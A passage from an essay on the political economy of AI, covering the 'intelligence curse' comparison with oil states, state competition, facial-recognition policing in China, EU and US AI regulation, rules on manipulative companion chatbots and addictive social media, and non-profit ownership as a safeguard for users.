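The argument above is about incentives, and it depends on AI becoming very capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If a state's machines can't repair a water main, it still needs plumbers, who can put pressure on it by striking.

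### The parallel with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in a series of essays, The Intelligence Curse (2025), which compares AI with oil. A state funded by oil, which political scientists call a rentier state, has little financial reason to educate people beyond what the oil industry needs. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, company taxes provided 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. If rich countries' budgets start to look like those of oil states, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse has begun. They expect it to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil runs out and producing it still takes some workers.

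Oman and Equatorial Guinea show that a ruler's income doesn't determine how the ruler treats people. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths only fell from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, therefore greatly exaggerates when it says most citizens of oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

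The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that surveillance and armed drones would weaken such threats, so a regime could take the benefits back.

Norway is the more hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. Today's democracies would begin receiving AI revenue in roughly the position Norway was in when it found oil. The comparison is imperfect because oil never made Norwegians' work unnecessary.

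### When welfare stops paying for itself

Suppose a government spends 5 on schools and clinics, which raises citizens' output by 20%, and it taxes that output at 30%. If citizens would otherwise produce *Y*, the government gets back

0.3 × 0.2 × Y = 0.06Y

| Citizens' output | Extra output | Extra tax | Net gain to the treasury | Net gain to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
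| 60 | 12 | 3.6 | −1.4 | 7 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.2 | −3.8 | −1 |

When citizens produce 100, the programme pays for itself. If AI has cut their share to 60, it returns only 3.6, less than it costs, and a treasury considering only its own budget would cancel it. The programme breaks even when citizens produce about 83.

But when citizens' output is 60, the programme still adds 12 to the country's output at a cost of 5. Cancelling it would slightly enrich the treasury but shrink the economy, so competition with other countries wouldn't require the cut. A ruler who wanted the revenue would still make it. The programme costs the country more than it adds only when citizens' output falls below 25. On these numbers, the intelligence curse starts as a conflict between rulers and citizens, and keeping the programme becomes a handicap against other states only much later.

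The programme's return also depends on how much citizens produce, not on their share of the economy. If AI doubled the economy to 200 and citizens produced 60% of it, their output would be 120 and the programme would return 7.2. Even then, a government with only 5 to spend might prefer data centres if they returned 8.

A government that taxes AI can afford more welfare even as it loses the financial motive to provide it. But taxing AI may be difficult. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises output by 12% but shifts income towards capital, which many countries tax more lightly than wages. If foreigners own the new capital, much of that income escapes tax altogether. Similarly, in the simulated economy of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), most of the lasting surplus leaves as licence fees to foreign owners of AI. Taxes on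 companies, robots or computing largely miss this surplus, but a levy in the country where the customers are would reach it. Unlike Saudi Arabia, countries without large AI firms may therefore still depend on their citizens' taxes, and so have reason to look after them, but have less money to do it with.

The fiscal example leaves out most of politics. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who will never repay the money in taxes, because pensioners vote, the law entitles them to pensions and most people think the spending is right. A government that its people consider illegitimate also has to spend more on coercion. Some rulers care what happens to their people. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but they expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run.

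They also warn that a state which funds a basic income by taxing AI firms could fall behind its rivals. Suppose one country spends 10% of its output on a basic income that does nothing for growth, and a rival invests the same share at a 10% annual return. The rival would grow about one percentage point a year faster and be roughly a fifth larger after 20 years. That is a real loss, but a state can survive alongside a much larger economy, as Denmark does with about a tenth of Germany's output.

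### What rivals can force a state to do

A rival's lead matters more if the rival can use it to conquer or coerce. Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue in International Studies Quarterly (2024) that states can choose only among structures that survive competition. A new technology can make better societies possible and still leave people worse off if the most competitive societies it allows are bad ones. The Intelligence Curse recounts that bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so they favoured a small warrior elite. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. On this view, people in the industrial era were fortunate that educated and fairly free populations also made countries strong.

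Some historical evidence supports the idea that states that govern for welfare lose to states that govern for control. *Technological Change and the International System* finds in two centuries of data that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, apparently because their leaders feared attack or coercion. But a country can adopt a technology quickly without treating its people worse.

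*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the usual account, associated with the sociologist Charles Tilly, that rulers extract more from their subjects because they need to pay for wars. It suggests that leaders extract as much as they can regardless of the foreign threat, because they always have rivals at home. If so, an agreement between states to slow down would ease the pressure on citizens less than Kulveit and colleagues hope.

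### Whether democracies grow more slowly

Democracy is the closest thing to governing for welfare that economists have measured across many countries. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run. Countries often democratise after an economic slump, which can distort a before-and-after comparison, so the researchers adjusted for each country's earlier path of growth. They got similar results when they reweighted countries by how likely they were to democratise, and when they used regional waves of democratisation to predict which countries would change. In the working paper, they attribute the gain to more investment and schooling, economic reforms, better public services and less unrest.

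Earlier research was much less favourable. Robert Barro found in the 1990s that democracy helped growth in very unfree countries but slowed it once people had a moderate amount of freedom. *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the academic evidence for an effect on growth "at best weak".

Even if democracy does raise income per person by 20%, that gain is small beside other differences between countries. Acemoglu and colleagues spread it over three decades, or about 0.6% a year. China's income per person rose roughly tenfold in the three decades after 1990 without democracy. The finding is good evidence that governing with consent didn't hold countries back in the past, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the work. Democracy seems to help partly by increasing schooling, which would help less if employers no longer needed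 educated people.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

AI could also strengthen autocracies directly. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched reports of protests and other unrest in China with 28,023 contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies' purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, the researchers used weather conditions that affect whether people gather, such as thunderstorms. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

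They also found evidence that the technology worked. Weather that usually leads to unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher. With a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible rather than a more modern local government. The estimate for AI alone is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

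Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits had desk jobs. This is an early and limited example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a state that relies on cameras instead of officers has fewer police who might side with protesters.

The suppliers benefited too. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm was producing about ten more software products than before, an increase of 48.6%, and some of the new software was for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other AI firms suffered, and security contracts led to more commercial software than contracts with other public bodies in the same places. A state that restricts police surveillance to protect its citizens' welfare may therefore give up some innovation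 as well as some control.

The study doesn't compare China with a democracy, so it can't show which innovates more. Security contracts in places without unrest increased commercial software about as much, so the firms didn't need repression. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. They also mention that American military research produced the internet. Facial recognition is a favourable case for autocrats because the state is the main customer and holds the data, but it is less clear how a government would gain from letting chatbots flatter people about their marriages.

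### Whether open borders lower protection

Capital can leave a country more easily than most people can, so a race between states should appear first in tax. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) found that among 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999, a country typically cut its corporate tax rate by about 0.7 percentage points when the average rate in the others fell by one point. Yet lower company taxes haven't generally meant smaller welfare states. Dani Rodrik found in 1998 that countries more exposed to trade tended to have larger governments, possibly because their people wanted insurance against shocks from abroad.

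Studies of workers' rights suggest that trade can either weaken or strengthen protection, depending on whether a government responds to its competitors or to the countries that buy its exports. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) found that when some countries weakened their labour standards, others tended to follow, more in enforcement than in the laws themselves. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) found that developing countries that exported to places with strong labour laws tended to strengthen their own.

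### Europe's delay and Washington's threat

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious general law on AI, but in 2026 the EU postponed some of its main requirements. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the vote on the amendment as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

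Competitiveness was an explicit motive for the law. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the law's adoption in June, a minister called it a decisive step towards "a more competitive European Union". According to the statement, the law traces back to a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

The delay also had a practical cause, since the bodies writing the technical standards that firms can follow to show compliance had missed two deadlines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the first of these standards came out only that month. The delay might have happened even without foreign competition, though a government that cared less about its firms' costs could have insisted on the original date.

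The same law tightened other rules. It banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gave some existing systems three extra months, instead of six, to start marking AI-generated content. Raposo (2026), a critic who considers the AI Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels only bought time. Employees and job applicants have to wait longer for protection. People who use a chatbot for personal advice lose less, because most such use was never in the high-risk category.

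The US federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and threatening to withhold some federal grants. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would endanger America's lead over China. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) judged California the most exposed because it had passed more AI rules than any other state. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected that an executive order can't block a state law by itself.

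Six months later, the order seemed to have discouraged few legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, some of them from Republicans. At that point the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money. By October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's AI law. The administration had also said it would spare laws that protect consumers and children, which include many of the rules on how chatbots treat people.

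Competition still affected what the states passed. Lawmakers had retreated from broader bills, including some that would have made developers responsible for biased systems, after governors vetoed or derailed those bills as too onerous for the industry. The fear of losing AI firms has so far delayed and narrowed protection in Europe and America but hasn't removed it.

### When a strict rule spreads

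A large market can also raise standards elsewhere. California set strict limits on car exhaust in the 1960s and 1970s. Carmakers met them to keep selling there, and other states later adopted California's standards. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide. Apple switched the iPhone to the EU's required charging socket in 2023 and sold the new model everywhere.

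AI rules have begun to spread between states in a similar way. California and New York require developers of the largest models to plan against catastrophes. Illinois legislators built on those laws and added independent audits. Their bill passed almost unanimously, and the governor signed it in July 2026. These laws mostly concern disasters such as biological attacks, so they don't yet show that rules on flattery or manipulation will spread too.

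Strict rules survive competition best when they apply to every firm that sells in a country, wherever it is based. A firm can avoid a tax on data centres by building them elsewhere, but a firm that moved from Paris to Singapore would still have to obey a ban on manipulative goodbye messages if it sold to French users. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the AI Act covers firms worldwide that put AI on the EU market. Firms can still threaten to stay out of a market or enter it late. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months after the United States. That threat works better against a small country than against the EU, which has 450 million people.

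Users elsewhere may not benefit, however. Making two kinds of iPhone is expensive, but an AI company can change its assistant's standing instructions by country at almost no cost, so it could offer a candid assistant in France and a flattering one in Brazil. But if a rule requires a change to the model's training, it may be cheapest to train one model and sell it to everyone.

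## Rules that bind every competitor

A companion app that stops making users feel guilty when they say goodbye loses the messages they would have stayed to write, while its rivals keep theirs. If a law bans the tactic for every app sold in the country, dropping it no longer puts an app at a disadvantage. This works even if firms don't care about their users and the users never notice the difference.

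The yearly gain from adding a harmful feature, per user, is roughly

G = (a − c)m − xV − qD

Here *m* is the number of extra messages the feature produces, and *a* and *c* are again the revenue and cost per message. The feature increases the user's chance of leaving by *x*, and a customer is worth *V* to the firm. *q* is the chance that the firm has to pay for the harm, and *D* is the amount it would pay. A firm that does without the feature gives up *G*, and different rules reduce *G* in different ways.

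| Instrument | Effect on profit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a design feature | Removes that feature's extra use (*m*) | Firms look for substitutes |
| Liability for harm | Raises the expected payment (*qD*) | Slow, and harm is hard to prove |
| Duty of loyalty to the user | Removes income from acting against the user (part of *a*) | Courts must decide what is disloyal |
| Warnings and disclosure | Make users likelier to leave (*x*) | People ignore them |
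| Age limits | Remove the profit from children | Ages are hard to check |
| Tax on digital advertising | Lowers revenue per message (*a*) | Misses subscriptions |

### Liability, taxes and loyalty

In the earlier advertising example, doubling a person's use raised profit by $3 a month, or $36 a year. If each person who proves serious harm wins $6 million, the design becomes unprofitable once more than about one user in 167,000 wins each year. Liability therefore strongly deters rare disasters but does little about small, common harms, such as being slightly less willing to apologise to a friend, because hardly anyone would sue over them.

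An advertising tax has to be high to change firms' behaviour. In the same example, an ad brings in 3 cents a message and an answer costs 2 cents. A 3% tax, the rate France introduced for large digital firms in 2019, would lower the margin from 1 cent to 0.91 cents. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. A firm above that threshold would lose half a cent on each extra message, so it would no longer have a reason to prolong chats. Banchio and colleagues argue that such taxes would encourage firms to switch to subscriptions, which depend more on lasting value to users. But many people who now use an assistant for free might then get a worse one or none.

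A duty of loyalty would require a firm to act in the interests of the people who rely on it, as a trustee must. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed one for companies that hold personal data. Applied to assistants, it could make a firm hand over any commission it earned by recommending a more expensive flight. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, which would conflict with loyalty to users when the business depends on advertising. One answer is to ban the payment that causes the conflict, as Britain did at the end of 2012 when it stopped investment advisers from taking commission on new products they recommended to ordinary savers.

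### A cap on harmful content

In the earlier two-platform market, each platform chooses a harmful share *h* between 0 and 1, use is 1 + *h*, and naive users always join the incumbent. Suppose the law caps *h* at 0.7. If the incumbent gives up on the aware users, each naive user now brings in at most 1.7 instead of 2. Restraint means setting *h* at 0.1, which keeps everyone and brings in 1.1 per user. That pays once the share of aware users exceeds

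1 − 1.1/1.7 = 35%

instead of 45%. The table shows users' average utility with and without the cap.

| Aware users | Naive, no cap | Naive, cap | Aware, no cap | Aware, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.40 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 30% | −0.33 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 40% | −0.23 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the legal cap, the worst outcome for naive users rises from −0.4 to −0.1. The biggest improvement comes when 40% of users are aware, because the incumbent then reduces its harmful share to 0.1, far below the cap. The cap makes naive users less profitable to exploit, so the incumbent prefers to keep all its users.

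A cap on harmful content can also strengthen the incumbent. Banchio and colleagues prove that it widens the range of conditions in which the incumbent can hold the whole market. In the 40% case, the cap lowers the incumbent's revenue from 1.2 to 1.1, but the entrant loses all its customers. With a cap of 0.1 or less, everyone joins the incumbent, no matter how few users are aware. A small firm that had attracted customers with a more honest product would lose its selling point.

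If the entrant then closed, a cap of 0.7 wouldn't stop the incumbent from raising *h* to 0.6, as a monopolist would. A cap of 0.3 would guarantee all the incumbent's users a utility of at least 0.3, even without a rival.

Warnings and age limits can also push a market past the threshold. Without a cap, if 40% of users are aware and a warning persuades one naive user in ten, the aware share rises to 46% and the remaining naive users' utility rises from −0.23 to 0.5. If only 10% are aware, the same warning raises the share to 19%, and the incumbent doesn't change its behaviour. Banchio and colleagues add that information helps people who don't know about the harm, while those who know but can't stop need default limits or tools that let them commit in advance.

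Suppose that 40 of every 100 users are aware, and that 20 are children, none of them aware. A law that excludes the children leaves 40 aware users out of 80, or 50%, so the incumbent moderates and the adults benefit too. But the adults gain nothing if the platform already shows children a separate feed.

### Cases against social media

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to features including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. As Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the Commission could fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. ByteDance had reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum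 fine about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

The Commission issued further preliminary findings about children in July. On 6 November, it objected to "rabbit holes" on TikTok, in which a user who watches sad videos gets more and more of them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok can contest the evidence before the Commission decides.

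Action against one firm doesn't bind its competitors. If TikTok had to give up infinite scroll while Instagram kept it, TikTok would incur a welfare penalty and many of its users would switch to other apps. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that the November findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. But the Commission would still have to bring a case against each one. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argues for clear, binding rules instead of quick fixes.

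In the United States, the pressure has come mainly from lawsuits. The first of California's coordinated trials on social media addiction began in January 2026. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Another verdict against Meta had come a day earlier in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). In October, Meta settled with another plaintiff, a teenager, during her trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

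One $6 million verdict gives Meta little financial reason to redesign Instagram, because the company takes in that much about every 15 minutes. Thousands of similar verdicts would give it a financial reason to do so. Two hundred awards of that size in a year would cost $1.2 billion, more than OpenAI's annualised ad revenue in August 2026.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Firms that don't comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

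By mid-January 2026, the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many of these children must have had several accounts. But early surveys found that many under-16s were still using accounts, and children can watch some videos without logging in.

The number of closed accounts shows that firms acted to comply with the ban, but not whether children sleep better or feel less lonely. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has commissioned a study that will follow young people and their families for at least two years. Because the ban covers the whole country, researchers cannot compare these young people with a similar group of Australians who are not subject to it.

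The ban doesn't cover AI assistants. A lonely 14-year-old who loses Instagram could spend the same hours with a companion chatbot. Since March 2026, separate Australian codes have required companion chatbots to check users' ages for sexual and self-harm content, but they don't stop children from using chatbots for ordinary conversation.

### Rules that cover AI assistants

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It requires operators to tell people that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise believe it is human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law covers systems that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer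 service. It could therefore apply to a general assistant as well as to an app like Replika.

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, far more than the $36 a year that harmful design earned per user in the advertising example. But little in the law would reduce that income. Legislators dropped a provision in an earlier version that would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people chatting. A teenager who spends two hours with a companion every evening would never see the reminder to take a break.

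Washington state's House Bill 2225, introduced in January 2026, targets manipulation more directly. It covers techniques that prolong a child's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as excessive praise and expressions of loneliness or guilt when the child wants to leave. These closely match the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, though adults remain exposed to them.

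China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 and finalised them in 2026. The draft barred firms from designing services to replace social contact or make people dependent. It required services to give all users, including adults, a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. It also required training data to reflect "core socialist values", so the rules increase both user protection and state control.

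Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers assistants used by adults, but a few extra minutes of chat or a little undeserved praise would rarely count as significant harm.

Chatbot companies have also been sued. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Character.AI and Google settled her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, which suggests that the threat of liability can change a product before any verdict, although the company was also under pressure from regulators.

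### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, which should include firms that sell AI assistants to consumers. The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread violations. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the law would apply a year after it entered into force.

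Whether a practice breaks consumer law often depends on whether it distorts a "transactional decision", such as a purchase. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal counts the decision to continue using a service as one. This could matter a great deal for assistants, because a companion app that manipulates someone into staying could break the law even if the person buys nothing. But Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal gives enough protection where AI agents are concerned.

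The proposal is weaker on addictive features. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that users could switch off features such as endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Few people use the time limits their phones already offer.

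An off switch could even harm naive users. In the two-platform market with 60% of users aware and no cap, everyone gets 0.5, because the incumbent has to keep its feed fairly clean to retain the aware users. If the law requires a switch and only the aware users turn off the harmful content, they stay with the incumbent and get 0.6. The incumbent can then keep the aware users without protecting naive ones, so it raises *h* to 1 for everyone who leaves the switch alone. Naive users fall to −0.4, and the incumbent's revenue rises from 1.1 to 1.4. Having the harmful content off by default would avoid this, provided that naive users didn't turn it on.

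### Whether the law can define welfare

Critics of such rules object that a regulator can hardly enforce a standard of welfare if philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. A vague duty to promote welfare could also let officials punish any product they disliked.

Most of these laws avoid the problem by defining harmful conduct instead, so a court can decide whether an app ignored a user's goodbye without a theory of the good life. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that two recent EU proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Regulators can also estimate harm across a population without settling what each person should want. In an impact assessment cited by Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness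 Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU.

Companies can evade a list of banned conduct by using tactics that aren't on it. If the law bans AI companions from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, a companion can instead say that it has just thought of something interesting, which may keep people talking longer and annoy them less. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add deceptive designs to its blacklist without a new law, and would ban attempts to get around its rules on digital fairness.

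Flattery is harder to regulate than endless scrolling, because it isn't a separate feature that a firm can remove. A regulator could test whether a model changes its verdict on a quarrel when the user changes sides. It would then have to decide how much flattery to permit, and the experiments on sycophancy don't show which level is best for users. The objection is therefore stronger against a law on how candid an assistant must be than against one on goodbye messages.

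### Who can afford to comply

Suppose complying with a rule costs every firm $5 million a year in age checks, audits and legal advice, whatever its size. That is 5 cents per customer for a firm with 100 million customers and $5 per customer for a firm with one million. A small firm may therefore lose more from the rule than it gains from the limits on its rivals, even if its own product was already harmless.

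Rules that bind every competitor can also reduce the number of competitors. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in 2022 that Europe's data protection law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have had little value, but a market with fewer newcomers has fewer chances to produce a better design. Lawsuits can have a similar effect, because Meta can afford to appeal while a small firm may run out of money. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but still warns people who welcomed the verdicts to consider what they are cheering for.

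The cost of compliance depends heavily on the kind of rule. A ban on manipulative goodbyes would cost Flourish, the wellness app that didn't use them, almost nothing, while a duty to file annual reports would cost it money without improving anything. Legislators can exempt small firms from paperwork, as Acemoglu and Johnson's threshold would exempt them from the tax. Legislators should be more careful about exempting small firms from bans, because some of the most manipulative companion apps come from companies much smaller than Meta or OpenAI.

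### Companionship that adults value

Rules against emotional dependence could also take away something people value. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Around the same time, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and many adult users described the change as losing a partner. The company restored the feature for existing customers the following month. Users reacted similarly when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

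Some of this attachment probably does people good. In experiments by De Freitas and other colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. China's draft barred services from aiming to replace social contact, but a housebound person may have little of it to begin with. A strict version of that rule could leave such a person worse off in their own judgment on reflection, which is the standard of welfare meant to justify the rule.

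Regulators can reduce this risk by protecting decisions that users have already made. A rule against guilt and pleading when a user says goodnight helps them leave as they intended, and the companion can be as affectionate as before in the morning. A compulsory limit on evening conversations would override the choice of users who want to keep talking. The case for doing that is stronger for a 13-year-old than for an adult, which is why most of the American rules are stricter for minors. But this leaves adults in a crisis with less protection. The Digital Fairness Act would recognise that a serious misfortune can impair an adult's judgement, so a court could hold a firm to a higher standard when it deals with a recently bereaved customer.

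## Ownership, interoperability and agreements that could shelter welfare objectives

A law against AI systems manipulating users who try to say goodbye does not stop firms from adopting a new tactic, and flattery is hard to define in law. Ownership can protect users more broadly because it affects how much a firm's leaders gain from harming users in any way.

### Non-profits and hidden quality

A family choosing a nursing home can inspect the rooms, but can't see how the staff treat a resident with dementia at night. If investors own the home, they can cut the night staff and keep the savings. A non-profit can also make a surplus, but it can't pay it out to the people who control it. In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that non-profits survive in markets where buyers can't judge quality, a problem he called *contract failure*. *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise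 in Human Services* explains that managers who can't personally profit from poor service have less incentive to provide it.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, show that even an entirely selfish founder may prefer to set up a non-profit. In their model, the founder can cut quality after the customer has agreed to pay, in ways that a contract can't prevent. A non-profit's founder can enjoy a surplus only indirectly, for example through a nicer office, so each dollar of it is worth less to them. Warren, in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, adds that these perks may also lose their appeal quickly as they accumulate.

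Suppose an honest service costs $80 to provide and is worth $100 to the customer. Skimping saves $10, but it makes the service worth $15 less to the customer and causes the founder guilt and reputational harm equivalent to $6. The founder of a non-profit values each dollar of surplus at 50 cents.

| | For-profit | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's gain from skimping | 10 − 6 = $4 | 5 − 6 = −$1 |
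| Price customers will pay | $85 | $100 |
| Founder's total benefit | 85 − 70 − 6 = $9 | (100 − 80)/2 = $10 |

The for-profit founder would get $20 by promising not to skimp, but nobody would believe the promise. Non-profit status makes it believable. But if customers don't expect skimping, they pay either firm $100, and the for-profit founder's benefit rises to $24. So a selfish founder has a reason to set up a non-profit AI company only if enough users know that other companies' assistants might exploit them.

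Glaeser and Shleifer don't assume that customers know less than the founder. A subscriber may notice that an update has made an assistant more flattering but still have no contract clause to invoke.

Contract failure theory is worse at predicting where non-profits appear. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation* (1997) notes that car owners have just as much trouble judging a repair, yet non-profit garages are rare. Most dental practices are for-profit too, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025). *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy.

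### The evidence from nursing homes

Studies of nursing homes mostly support Hansmann. *Ownership and quality in markets with asymmetric information* (2012) found that for-profit homes in Minnesota provided lower quality in several respects, especially those that residents and families find hard to observe. *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care* (Chou, 2002) found that the difference between for-profit and nonprofit homes appeared where buyers were poorly informed. Research reviewed in *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found that for-profit homes gave worse care to residents who had dementia or no living relatives. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* notes that among 952 for-profit homes in California, the most profitable quarter or so had the most serious violations.

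Most of these studies compare different homes at one point in time, so differences between their residents may explain part of the gap. Price may explain another part. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) examined all 10,168 homes in Germany. For-profit homes did worse in five of six quality categories, but they also charged about 10% less. The more expensive non-profit and public homes still made up 59% of the total. Many of them belong to long-established church charities, an advantage that a new AI company wouldn't have.

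AI companies also need far more capital than nursing homes, and a non-profit can't sell shares in itself. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 created a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Such companies can still pay profits to shareholders, so they lack the restriction that Hansmann's theory depends on. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a company that neglects its public purpose, but its users can't.

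A government can also pay a non-profit to provide a service. Eggleston (2024) argues in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government* that this can be the best choice when the non-profit's mission makes it likely to respect the spirit of the contract in unforeseen situations. An AI assistant for schools or patients would encounter many such situations.

### Public broadcasters and public AI

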